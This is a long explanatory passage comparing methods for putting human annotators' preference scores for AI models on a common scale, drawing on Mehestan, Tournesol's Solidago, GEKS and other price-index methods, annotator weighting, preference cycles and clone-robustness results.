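Mehestan recovered the true values once annotators scored enough items. Min-max normalization followed by a median did not recover them even at the higher coverage levels, but it did better than Mehestan when coverage was very low. At 2% coverage, an annotator scores about six items, and fewer than 1% of pairs of annotators have two items in common, even before the removals, so Mehestan has almost nothing to compare. A developer with coverage this low should collect more overlapping scores before trying to match scales.

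In another test, malicious annotators all submitted the same random scores for every item, while honest ones scored only about 8% of items. Mehestan was more robust to the malicious annotators with L = 0.1 than with no limit on influence. The honest annotators' scales differed only in unit and zero, so the experiments test how well Mehestan corrects for differences in scale, but not how well it works when people disagree.

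### Mehestan as an index number method

No published work seems to compare Mehestan with index number methods, but the comparison can be made from Mehestan's formulas. Mehestan takes the arithmetic mean of the ratios between two annotators' score gaps, which is a Carli index. This index fails the reversal test, so each annotator's scores can appear to need stretching to match the other's. GEKS would use a geometric mean, which passes the test. Mehestan's theorem is unaffected, because all the ratios are equal when annotators agree about the items.

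Near-ties make the problem worse. Suppose one annotator scores two answers at 0.50 and 0.51, while another scores them at 0.2 and 0.8. The second gap is 60 times the first. If the two annotators' gaps are equal on nine other pairs, the arithmetic mean of the ten ratios is 6.9, while their geometric mean is about 1.5. Someone who scores at random will have many near-ties on pairs where others see large differences, so Mehestan may stretch the least informative annotators' scores the most. The robust mean limits this effect, but only partly when many people take part.

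Step 3 also has a counterpart in price statistics, the method Irving Fisher called the "blended system", which Balk includes in his survey. It is GEKS with arithmetic averages instead of geometric ones. Mehestan's scale factors have the same form, with average gap ratios in place of Fisher indexes.

A larger difference from GEKS appears when annotators overlap unevenly. Suppose the same true gap spans 1, 2 and 4 points for annotators 1, 2 and 3. Annotator 2 shares items with both of the others, but they share none with each other. One round of ordinary averaging gives these results:

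| Annotator | Gap before | Ratios averaged | Factor | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

Annotator 3's gap is still twice annotator 1's. Geometric means would leave the same twofold difference, because it comes from the missing comparison, which also makes row means fail for items. Least squares would make all three gaps equal, since the ratios through annotator 2 are consistent. A second round of Mehestan's averaging would reduce the difference to a factor of 1.39, but each round gives a malicious annotator another chance to distort the scales, so the proof would have to divide the allowance L further.

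Mehestan limits each annotator's influence, while GEKS does not. Suppose ten people score every item, and one of them scores an answer a billion times too high. GEKS multiplies that answer's value by about 7.9, and a larger error would move it further. Allouah and colleagues point out that methods based on a set of reference items usually have no such limit either, because the results can jump when the set changes. The drawback of the limit is that an item with few scores stays close to zero even when everyone who scored it is right. That may be acceptable on a public website, but least squares is the better choice for a small group of trusted annotators whose scored items overlap unevenly.

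### How Tournesol uses Mehestan

Tournesol, the platform where people compare videos, uses a version of Mehestan to put its users' separate scores on one scale. This is one step in Solidago, its software for turning comparisons into public scores. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) report in *Solidago* that over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. Users made about 19 comparisons each on average, so many pairs of users can have few or no videos in common.

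Solidago changes Mehestan in four ways:

- It skips min-max normalization, because the limited range of grades already keeps people's units fairly similar.
- It builds the common scale from up to 100 calibration users, who are the most active people above a minimum level of trust. Everyone else's scale is then fitted to theirs.
- It uses the robust median instead of the plain average to combine the ratios between two people.
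- It tracks the uncertainty of every score. Two videos help to match scales only if both people's scores separate them clearly.

The last two changes largely solve the problem with near-ties. A median of ratios also comes close to passing the reversal test.

Hoang and colleagues used calibration users because most people are not active enough for Mehestan's guarantees to hold and the full calculation was too slow for Tournesol's small server. In index number terms, these users form a base group. The common scale depends on who is in the group, and the most active people influence the scale most, much as the largest countries do in Geary-Khamis.

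After matching the scales, Solidago moves the zero point. Unrated videos score zero by default, but people mostly choose good videos to compare, so an average rated video should score above zero. Solidago shifts the scores until about 15% of the scores for rated videos are below zero. It then divides all the scores by a robust measure of spread, because a few are extremely large.

Tournesol merges people's scores for a video with a robust version of the 20th percentile instead of the median. If 70% of a large group scores a video at 1 and 30% at −1, the median is 1 but the 20th percentile is −1. Tournesol does this deliberately, to favour videos that most people consider good over videos that divide them.

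Tournesol's online documentation, as of June 2026, still lists Mehestan as the default scaling step, with L = 0.1 and at most 100 calibration users. Such a low L may leave large differences in scale uncorrected. By the formula in Hoang and colleagues' appendix, 100 calibration users can move another calibration user's scaling factor away from 1 by at most 1.25 divided by that user's largest raw score. If that score is 5, Solidago can stretch or shrink the user's scores by at most 25%. In Hoang and colleagues' simulations, when people mostly rated videos they liked, a low L led to almost no scaling and made the final scores less accurate.

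### Comparing the strength of people's preferences

All these methods require a choice of how many of one person's points equal one of another's, but scores alone can't determine this. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. Allouah and colleagues follow John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, in which multiplying all of a person's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change their meaning. Someone's scores could therefore stay the same even if they came to care twice as much about every answer.

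Matching scales on shared items avoids the problem by assuming that these items, on average, matter equally to everyone. This assumption still allows one person to care much more than another about a particular answer. But the results can depend on which items the developer uses for matching.

In the Pell Grant example, the 80% of students with high incomes valued the grant information at −1 unit, and the other 20% valued it at 20. Suppose every student also scores another answer with and without a spelling error, and correcting the error is worth 1 unit to each of them. The table shows the average value of including the grant information after matching, in the high-income students' units.

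| Answers used to match scales | Average value of the grant information |
|---|---|
| Only the answers with and without it | −0.6 |
| Only the answers with and without the spelling error | 3.2 |
| Both pairs, using the geometric mean of the gaps | 0.09 |

Matching on the grant answers alone turns the comparison into a majority vote, so the chatbot again leaves the information out. Matching on the spelling error gives the true average, but only because everyone in the example cares equally about spelling. With real annotators, we can't tell from the scores whether they do.

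Price comparisons between countries have a firmer basis than comparisons of preferences between people, because a kilo of the same rice is the same amount of food in both countries. Asking annotators how much they would pay doesn't solve this problem, since a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which also assumes that people's preferences are equally strong overall.

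A developer can defend equal scales as a rule of fairness, like giving everyone one vote. The merged scores then measure support under that rule, so a high score doesn't show that an answer does people the most good. To measure benefit, the developer needs other evidence about what is at stake for each person, such as whether a tenant asking about mould has asthma.

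## Weighting annotators and reading their disagreements

Once annotators are on one scale, we still have to decide how much weight to give each of them. Price statisticians face the same choice with households. Suppose a rich household spends 900 a week, 10% of it on food, and a poor one spends 100, half on food. If food prices rise by 20% and nothing else changes, costs rise by 2% for the rich household and 10% for the poor one. A plutocratic index weights households by their spending, here 9 to 1, and gives inflation of 2.8%, while a democratic index weights them equally and gives 6%.

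Prais showed in 1959 that the standard consumer price index is plutocratic, because it weights each household's own index by its spending. *Whose Inflation?* (Ley, 2005) proves that this index differs from an equally weighted average of households' indexes only if some households spend more than others, rich and poor buy different things, and the prices of those things move differently. Ley cites estimates that the official index best fits a household at the 71st percentile of spending in Britain and the 75th in the United States.

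Martin (2022), in *Democratic Aggregation*, found that a democratic version of the main US index rose about 0.08 percentage points a year faster than the index itself between 2002 and 2021. For the chained Törnqvist index the gap was 0.19 points, but much of it came from rare, expensive purchases. Suppose every household spends 1,000 a month on ordinary goods and one in ten also buys a car for 9,000. Cars make up 47% of all spending, but the average household's share is 9%, because nine in ten households buy no car that month. Because one month's shopping is a poor guide to what a household consumes, Martin also tried grouping similar households and treating each group as one, which cut the gap to about 0.05 points.

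The economist Frank Fisher argues in *Price Index Aggregation* (2005) that the choice of weights depends on value judgments about how income should be distributed, and that neither method is satisfactory except in special circumstances.

### The busiest annotators

Labels take the place of money here, so pooling all the annotators' labels corresponds to a plutocratic index, and averaging each annotator's labels first corresponds to a democratic one.

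Suppose five annotators judge three models. Annotator 1 judges 80 prompts and values A, B and C at 4, 2 and 1 on each. The other four judge five prompts each and value the models at 1, 2 and 4. The table gives the geometric means, with B as the unit.

| Weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 1.52 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Every annotator counts equally | 0.66 | 1 | 1.52 |

The best model becomes the worst. Both rows are transitive, so GEKS would not change them, and there would be no cycle gap to alert the developer. Weighting people changes whose opinions the comparisons contain, while weighting pairs only changes how inconsistencies are spread.

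A few annotators can supply a large share of a dataset's labels. For OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web, five of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers provided about 80%. Anthropic's researchers vetted these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than on whether they agreed about which answers were better.

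Votes may be spread more evenly across annotators on public voting sites. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes by 8,096 people on computer-generated 3D objects, with a median of eight votes each, and describes this as broad engagement without a few "super voters". But based on the published figures, the 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes each could account for anywhere from about 12% to about 66% of the total.

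Equal weights have a cost too, because a single label reveals little about a person's opinion. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the average annotator prefers B to A. The usual statistical weight for a person with n labels is

1 / (variance between people + variance of one person's labels / n).

If people's true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the variance between people is 0.04 and the average variance of a single label around its annotator's true rate is about 0.21. Someone with one label then gets a weight of 4, and someone with 1,000 labels gets about 25, or six times as much. If everyone had the same true rate, the variance between people would be zero and each label would count equally, so pooling labels makes sense when all disagreement is noise. When people really differ, it makes more sense to weight them nearly equally. This assumes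 that people who label more don't hold unusual opinions. If they do, even six times the weight will bias the result. Martin's grouping suggests another option, which is to pool the labels of similar people who each gave only a few.

Weighting by person also requires knowing who cast each vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a log of Arena votes up to August 2024 that includes a code based on each voter's IP address. The code allows rough weighting by person, because people can share an address or use several. The newer Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) contain no voter identifiers, so outsiders can only count votes.

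### What leftover cycles can mean

Whether people really differ is hard to tell from the merged comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the treatment of disagreement, as noise or as signal, among the field's open questions. A cycle in the merged data has several possible causes, and further judgments can help tell them apart:

| Cause | What further judgments would show |
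|---|---|
| Noise | The gap shrinks as each pair gets more judgments |
| Uneven coverage | The gap disappears when the same people judge every pair |
| Groups with different values | The gap remains in majority choices, but disappears within each group |

A developer can first check whether noise alone could explain a gap. With 100 votes on each of three closely matched pairs, each log-odds has a standard error of about 0.2, and their sum around the triangle has a standard error of about 0.35. The product of the three odds could therefore easily fall anywhere from 0.5 to 2, even if a single scale fits everyone.

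More votes help only if the errors are independent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't express an opinion, because people answer without having one or make one up from cues in the question. Inconsistency in its two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But removing annotators gives them a weight of zero. If they also share a background or point of view, the filter changes whose values count as well as how much noise remains.

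### Cycles that averages conceal

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in four language models' comparisons of news summaries from SummEval. For each of 30 articles, the models compared summaries by eight systems on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each article's eight summaries form 56 sets of three. Depending on the judge and the criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these sets contained a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one.

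Part of this contrast arises because each article has 56 chances to contain a cycle. The third column below shows how many articles would contain at least one if cycles occurred independently at the overall rate.

| Judge and criterion | Sets with a cycle | Articles expected to have one | Articles that had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, coherence | 0.8% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, coherence | 1.4% | 55% | 47% |
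| Llama 3.1 70B, fluency | 3.3% | 85% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, coherence | 4.1% | 90% | 50% |

For Llama on coherence, chance would give nearly the same figure. Mistral's cycles were much more concentrated. For its worst article, 17 of the 56 sets of three summaries contained a cycle, compared with an average of 14 for a judge choosing at random. Cycles also cluster, because reversing only the verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six of them.

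Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. Both descriptions can be true if judges make random errors mostly when summaries are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues likewise found most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles among nearly equal chatbots. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the ranking of systems closer to the human ranking. But this was a weak test, because there were only eight systems and the methods' agreement with the human ranking never differed by more than one pair out of 28. Because the judges were models, the study can't show how often differences in people's values cause cycles.

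### Six researchers and fifteen works

One person's ratios can also contradict each other. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Each spent one to two hours saying how many times as valuable one work was as another.

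The researchers largely agreed on the ranking but not on how far apart the values were. For one researcher, the most valuable work was worth about 126,000 times the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude). For another, it was worth about 4 trillion times as much (12.6 orders). The average range was 7.6 orders. Even with one vote each, the researchers don't have equal influence on a geometric mean, because the second researcher's full range counts about 2.5 times as much as the first's.

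The app sorted the works as people answered, which ruled out cycles in the order, but the ratios people gave were still inconsistent. One researcher's chain of three comparisons implied that one work was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times another, but the same researcher put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Sempere took the geometric mean of the estimates from all paths to a reference work that steadily rose or fell in value. With only these two paths, that would give 115. A reader, Ryan Carey, suggested fitting log values by least squares instead, which is GEKS for incomplete data. For the same two paths, this gives 62, because the direct comparison gets three quarters of the weight.

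Differences in values between people can't explain why one person's answers contradict each other. Disagreements between the researchers could still come from different values or from different beliefs about facts, such as how many people had read a work. Sempere suggests that participants first make their own estimates more consistent, then discuss them before anyone merges the results. If discussing the facts resolves a disagreement, the developer doesn't need separate scales for it.

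### What the GEKS gap measures in economics

Economists have a further interpretation of the gap between direct and GEKS comparisons. Preferences are homothetic if, at given prices, someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Balk shows that if all countries share the same homothetic preferences, GEKS approximates a true index of their living standards:

1. The cost of reaching a standard of living u at prices p is then F(u) × C(p), where C(p) depends only on prices.
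2. The true index compares the costs of two countries' standards of living at the same prices. C(p) cancels and leaves F(u2)/F(u1), which is the same at any prices and therefore transitive.
3. The theory assumes that people buy the cheapest basket that gives them their standard of living. A country's own basket, valued at another country's prices, then costs at least as much as the cheapest basket that would do equally well there. This makes the Laspeyres quantity index, which values both baskets at the base country's prices, an upper bound on the true index. Similar reasoning makes the Paasche version a lower bound.
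4. Both bounds still hold after averaging over all bridge countries, and GEKS with Fisher indexes is their geometric mean.

Balk calls homotheticity "patently unrealistic" and quotes the economist Afriat's observation that the rich have things the poor don't have at all. GEKS nevertheless imposes a homothetic structure on the data, so for each pair, the difference between the direct index and the GEKS value measures how far the data depart from that structure. In the three-response example, the difference is a factor of 1.26 for each pair. Even a large difference doesn't rule out GEKS, because Balk also justifies it using Törnqvist indexes, under assumptions that allow countries' preferences to be non-homothetic and to differ somewhat.

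Only part of this carries over to annotators. Homotheticity provides a relative value that stays the same from every point of view, and the counterpart for answers is one ratio that holds whichever people or criteria the developer uses. Like homotheticity, this can fail. For example, accuracy may matter most when answers are poor, and style when all of them are accurate. The GEKS gap then measures how far the merged comparisons are from a single scale, though it also includes noise and the effects of coverage. The third step has no counterpart, because annotators don't pay for answers or look for the cheapest basket, so there are no bounds and no reason to think that GEKS approximates a true value.

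### A tie that hides strong disagreement

Suppose three equally large groups hold the same values as the three annotators whose median ratios formed a cycle:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If two thirds of people prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C, their preferences form a Condorcet cycle with odds of 2 at every step. GEKS compares B with A by taking the geometric mean of the direct odds, counted twice, and the odds through C, counted once. The odds through C are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the result is the cube root of 2 × 2 × 1/4, which is 1, a tie. The other pairs also tie. Singh and Davidov give a similar example in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, in which a pure cycle of three items has no consistent part.

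The scores would be the same if everyone were indifferent between the answers. With choices, the developer can tell the two cases apart by the residual errors, which are zero if everyone is indifferent and large here. With ratios, the residual errors no longer show the difference, because each answer's values have a geometric mean of 2, so the developer can see the conflict only in the spread of people's values.

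The tie could mislead a developer who has to choose one answer for everyone. A fourth answer worth 1.9 to everyone would rank last, although A, B and C are each worth only 1 to a third of the people. Publishing the standard deviation of people's log values next to each score would show this disagreement. It is 0.82 doublings for A, B and C and zero for the fourth answer. If the developer can instead give each group its favourite, everyone gets an answer worth 4.

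### One scale or several

A developer who releases one model for everybody has to make one choice, and a single scale makes the trade-offs explicit. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) notes that many purposes require one national price index even if inflation differs between groups. Separate indexes don't remove the weighting problem, because an index for the elderly still averages rich and poor people.

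Chen and colleagues provide evidence that relative judgments are stable enough for comparisons made at different times to share a scale. They studied 1.26 million blind votes between pairs of models, using only models that never changed. In 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, and the same voters became harsher. But among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A scale built from comparisons can therefore stay steady while people's standards rise. This stability doesn't imply agreement, since a model that wins 70% of votes every month may be rejected by the same 30% of people each time.

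In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model treats people's choices as noisy estimates of one shared truth, although people can legitimately have different values. This is one reason to use several scales. Moondra and colleagues looked for such differences in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They counted a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the actual winner a high enough probability. One global ranking covered 21% of the votes, while a set of five covered over 96%.

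That comparison overstates the case, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it. Two sharply opposed rankings could cover nearly every vote even if people voted at random. The results by language are better evidence. Rankings for single languages and language families separated the models much more than rankings from random groups of votes did. Grok-4 ranked in the top five globally but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these rankings may be unreliable, since the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes.

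A developer can test whether a group needs its own scale by fitting one to half of the group's annotators and predicting the other half's choices. If the group's scale predicts them no better than the common scale, the difference between the scales was probably noise, or the group is too small for its scale to be useful. When no known characteristic divides people neatly, the developer can keep the whole distribution of values for each answer. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, mentions a later exercise like Sempere's in which people gave distributions instead of single numbers.

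ONS already combines these approaches, publishing its plutocratic consumer price index alongside democratic Household Costs Indices for all households and for separate groups. In the year to September 2026, the democratic index for all households rose by 3.9% and the consumer price index by 3.5%, partly because only the democratic index includes Council Tax and mortgage interest. Costs rose by 4.1% for low-income households and 3.7% for high-income ones, mainly because of energy prices. Three months earlier, inflation had been slightly higher for the high-income group. Differences between groups of annotators could reverse just as quickly when new models arrive, so a developer who keeps separate scales should recheck them with each release.

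## Properties that a merged scale can and cannot have

A merging method can give odd results. Adding a copy of one answer can change the gap between two others, and a method can rank A above B even though every annotator prefers B. Price statisticians look for such problems with the test approach, in which they list the properties a good method should have and work out which methods have them. Irving Fisher's 1922 book is the landmark work on comparisons between two periods, and in 1986 Diewert published the first fairly complete list of properties for comparisons among many countries.

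### Balk's tests

Balk compares fifteen methods using tests on volumes, meaning how much each country consumes once price differences are removed. With annotators, quantities correspond to their values for an item, and prices, which determine how much each good counts, correspond to the weights a developer gives the annotators for that item. Each item can also have its own weight in the calculation, as in weighted GEKS.

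| Test | Meaning for items and annotators |
|---|---|
| Positivity and continuity | Every item has a positive value, and small changes in the data cause only small changes in values |
| Proportional quantities | If every annotator values B at twice A, B is worth twice A |
| Proportional prices | If annotators' relative weights are the same at every item, each item's value is the weighted sum of its scores |
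| Proportionality | If all annotators double their values for one item, and its own weight doubles too, its ratios to other items double and all other ratios stay the same |
| Units | Rescaling all the weights at one item changes nothing, and neither does rescaling an annotator's points if the weight per point changes to match |
| Symmetry | The order in which the developer lists items or annotators doesn't matter |
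| Partitioning | Splitting one item into identical parts doesn't affect the other items |
| Tiny countries | An item whose values and weight shrink to nothing stops affecting the others |
| Monotonicity | If an annotator raises their value for an item, its share of the total value rises |

A developer should check this list before adopting it. The proportional prices test requires weighted sums, so the geometric mean with fixed weights fails it, although that mean has several properties needed for annotators' ratios. Two more of Diewert's twelve tests raise similar doubts. Additivity requires one set of prices that values every country's goods, and the other test requires agreement with the Fisher index when the countries form two uniform blocs. Balk omits both because additivity would exclude every non-additive method and the other test favours the Fisher index.

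None of Balk's fifteen methods passes every test, and none of the ten methods Diewert studied passes all twelve of his tests. The table shows Balk's results for four methods, except for monotonicity.

| Method | How it works | Tests it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GEKS | Geometric mean over all bridges | Proportionality, partitioning |
| Geary-Khamis | Finds common prices and each country's unit together, using arithmetic averages | Proportionality |
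| Van IJzeren | Minimizes the sum of the ratios of Laspeyres indexes to the final indexes | Proportionality |
| Rao | Resembles Geary-Khamis, but uses geometric averages weighted by spending shares | Proportional quantities, partitioning, tiny countries |

Counting failed tests is a poor way to choose a method. Geary-Khamis fails only one of these tests, but that failure reflects the influence of large participants on everyone else's results. It also fails monotonicity, even with two countries, while Van IJzeren's method passes. *Transitivity, Substitution Bias and the Fixed Basket Multilateral Walsh Index* (Abe and Rao, 2022) reports that GEKS fails monotonicity in extreme cases.

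### Copies of an item

GEKS's problem with partitioning matters for AI evaluation because datasets and leaderboards often contain near-copies. Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of A to the three-response example, with the same ratios to B and C. B's base-2 log ratios to A, the copy, B and C are 1, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 1/4. C's are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 3/4. C's lead over B shrinks from two thirds of a doubling to half a doubling, or from 1.59 to 1.41 times B, although nobody has said anything new about either. This happens because the route through A makes B and C equal, and the copy adds a second such route. With eight versions of A, C would be worth only 1.15 times B.

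A developer can prevent this by splitting A's weight between A and its copy. If each gets half of A's old weight as a bridge, the two routes together count as much as the original one, and C is again worth 1.59 times B. Balk lists both proportionality and partitioning as failures of GEKS, but the formula suggests that a developer faces only one of these failures at a time. With equal weights, copies distort the results. If an item's weight grows with its value, doubling everyone's values for A doubles its weight, which affects B and C just as adding a copy would.

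Bradley-Terry rankings have a similar weakness. In an earlier example, B ranked first although 60% of people preferred A to both B and C. With only A and B on a leaderboard, A wins 60% of the votes and ranks first. Everyone ranks C just below B, so if C is added, B wins every comparison with C and moves into first place. A company could therefore raise its main model's rank by also entering a slightly worse version.

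In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust to approximate clones, which are answers so similar that every annotator values them almost equally. To fix this, they weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, the possible answers fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last corner gives the two versions weights of 0.025 and 0.395, or 0.42 in total, and the other two weights barely change. As with GEKS, near-copies share a weight instead of each getting a full one.

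Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The ordinary reward model scored romance highest at first, but art highest after near-copies were added. The weighted version's scores hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies matter in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer measures the distance between answers.

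Some real votes contain perfect clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) counts 34 pairs of them in its figure-skating data and 1,240 in its deliberation data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a model-evaluation rule whose result doesn't change when someone adds weaker clones. The result gives the probability of choosing each model, so it can show which models to use but not how much better one is than another.

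### Why item-specific weights require data on other items

A developer may want the comparison of B with A to use only data on A and B. Index theorists call this property characteristicity. Balk quotes the economist László Drechsler, who defended it by saying that using Indian weights to compare the Netherlands with Belgium "would be considered wrong by everybody". GEKS does not have this property, and no transitive method can have it if its weights vary from item to item. Balk's argument for this has four steps, in which the data on an item are the annotators' values for it and their weights there.

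1. If the index uses only data on the two items, and treats all pairs alike, there is one function f with I(i,j) = f(data on j, data on i).
2. Transitivity requires f(j,i) = f(j,k) / f(i,k) for any third item k. The left side doesn't contain k, so the right side can't depend on it. With k held fixed, the index becomes a ratio, g(j)/g(i).
3. If every annotator values i and j equally, the index should be 1. Then g(j) must equal g(i), even if the weights at the two items differ.
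4. Changing the weights therefore never changes g, so the index depends only on the annotators' values.

So in the doctor example, no formula can at once give the doctor more weight on medical answers, remain transitive, treat equally valued answers as equal, and ignore C when comparing A with B.

Weights that stay the same for every item are still possible because they are part of the function g, not an item's data. Abe and Rao restate a 1979 theorem by Funke, Hacker and Voeller that narrows the choice further. Among indexes that use only two items' data, the geometric mean with fixed positive weights is the only one that is transitive, equals 1 when the items' values are equal, rises when an annotator's value for the second item rises, doubles when all the second item's values double, and does not depend on units.

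Even a developer who cares only about the order of the items faces a similar conflict. For at least three countries and two goods, van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, proved that no method satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Weak continuity: if one country ranks above another, a small enough change in the data doesn't alter this.
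- Dependence on prices: prices affect the ranking in at least some cases.
- Weak ranking restriction: a country that consumes more of every good ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant countries: the order of two countries depends only on data about those two.

For annotators, the second condition requires that item-specific weights matter, and the third, the weak ranking restriction, requires that an item everyone values more rank higher. The proof first shows that, under the other three conditions, one function g of an item's values and weights must determine every ranking. If g depends on the weights, two items with the same values can score differently because their weights differ. If all the values of the lower-scoring item are then raised very slightly, it still scores lower by continuity, although every annotator now values it more than the other item. This violates the weak ranking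 restriction.

A method can satisfy any three of the four conditions by violating the other one. Geary-Khamis violates independence. Adding up each item's scores with its own weights violates the ranking restriction. For example, suppose two annotators score A at 10 and 2 and B at 11 and 3, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for A but 0.25 and 0.75 for B. A gets 8 and B gets 5, although both annotators prefer B. Fixed weights violate dependence on prices, and a method that uses prices to break ties violates continuity. Van Veelen notes that GEKS violates both independence and the ranking restriction.

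The theorem is less troubling for annotators than for countries. In van Veelen's example, ignoring prices could mean that a car counts no more than a tire, but giving every annotator the same weight on every item is reasonable. The conflict returns when judgments are missing, because an annotator who has not scored an item in effect has zero weight on it. Most preference data therefore have item-specific weights, whether or not the developer wants them.

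In 1997, Dowrick and Quiggin extended the Fisher index to many countries and kept many of its desirable properties, which seems to contradict the theorem. Quiggin and van Veelen (2007), in *Multilateral Indices*, explain that van Veelen's conditions apply to every possible table of prices and quantities, whereas Dowrick and Quiggin used revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they buy. Methods that assume shared preferences don't have to work for tables that no shared preferences could produce. Similarly, annotators who all have the same scale cause no conflict, but a developer can't assume a shared scale when people disagree.

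### Comparisons that involve neither item

When annotators have compared every pair, the GEKS value of B relative to A depends on how A and B compare with C and D, but not on how C compares with D. Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, shows that when some pairs are missing, no method can have this property and also take account of the strength of an item's opponents.

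Csató's version of independence requires only that a comparison between two other items does not affect the order of A and B. Under the competing condition, self-consistency, an item ranks above another if it does better against equally strong opponents, or equally well against stronger ones. The method's own ranking determines which opponents are stronger.

Four items are enough to show the conflict. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, D ties with A, and D beats C. No one compares A with C or B with D.

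1. A and C both faced B and D. A tied with both, while C tied with B and lost to D, so A must rank above C.
2. D and B both faced A and C. D tied with A and beat C, while B tied with both, so D must rank above B.
3. A and B each have two ties. If B ranked at least as high as A, then A's opponents, B and D, would be stronger than B's opponents, A and C. Self-consistency would then put A above B, which is a contradiction, so A must rank above B.
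4. If C had beaten D instead, the same reasoning would put B above A. The order of A and B therefore depends on a comparison that involves neither.

If D's win over C is worth one doubling, least squares puts A a quarter of a doubling above B. If C wins instead, B is ahead by the same amount. Adding up each item's results keeps A and B tied in both cases but ignores the strength of their opponents. Csató considers self-consistency harder to dispute than independence, a view that favours least squares when coverage is uneven. The two properties don't conflict when annotators have compared every pair equally often, or when there are three items or fewer.

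Least squares also keeps a limited form of independence that is useful for leaderboards. Suppose a company enters three models, and voters have compared each outside model equally often with each of the three. Then extra votes between the company's own models can't change the order of the outside models.

### When GEKS overrules everyone

GEKS can even reverse a preference that all annotators share. Suppose three annotators each judge one pair, and their private values, in doublings, are as follows:

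| Annotator | A | B | C | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | B is 0.1 above A |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | A is 1 above C |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | C is 1 above B |

All three annotators put B 0.1 doublings above A, a ratio of 1.07. But the indirect comparison through C puts A 2 doublings above B, because the annotator who compared A with C dislikes C, and the one who compared B with C likes it. GEKS averages the two comparisons, counting the direct one twice and the indirect one once, so A ends up (2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.6 doublings above B, a ratio of 1.52.

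If all three annotators had judged every pair, the geometric mean with equal weights would have put B ahead by 0.1 doublings, and GEKS would have left that unchanged. But full coverage doesn't guarantee that B stays ahead if the weights vary between items. Suppose the doctor and annotator 2 both judge every pair. Both place B 0.1 doublings above A, but the doctor places C 1 doubling below A, and annotator 2 places it 1 above. If the doctor's weights are 0.75 at A, 0.25 at B and 0.5 at C, the doctor's low placement of C counts for more in the comparison with A than in the comparison with B. The Törnqvist indexes then put A 0.25 above C and C 0.15 above B. Comparing A with B through C therefore puts A ahead by 0.4, and GEKS puts A ahead by (0.4 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.07 doublings, although both annotators placed B higher.

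A developer can check for such reversals by looking for pairs where all or nearly all direct judgments favour one item but the final scale places the other higher.

### Common weights and the multilateral Walsh index

Abe and Rao propose the multilateral Walsh index, which can't overrule everyone in this way. It prices the same basket in every country. The amount of each good in the basket is the geometric mean of the amounts that all the countries consume. They prove that it is the only fixed-basket index that is transitive, treats countries symmetrically and stays the same when a country's consumption of every good grows by the same factor. It also satisfies monotonicity.

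For annotators, the steps are:

1. Take the geometric mean of each annotator's weights at all the items. This is the annotator's common weight.
2. Multiply each of the annotator's scores by that weight.
3. Add up the results for each item.

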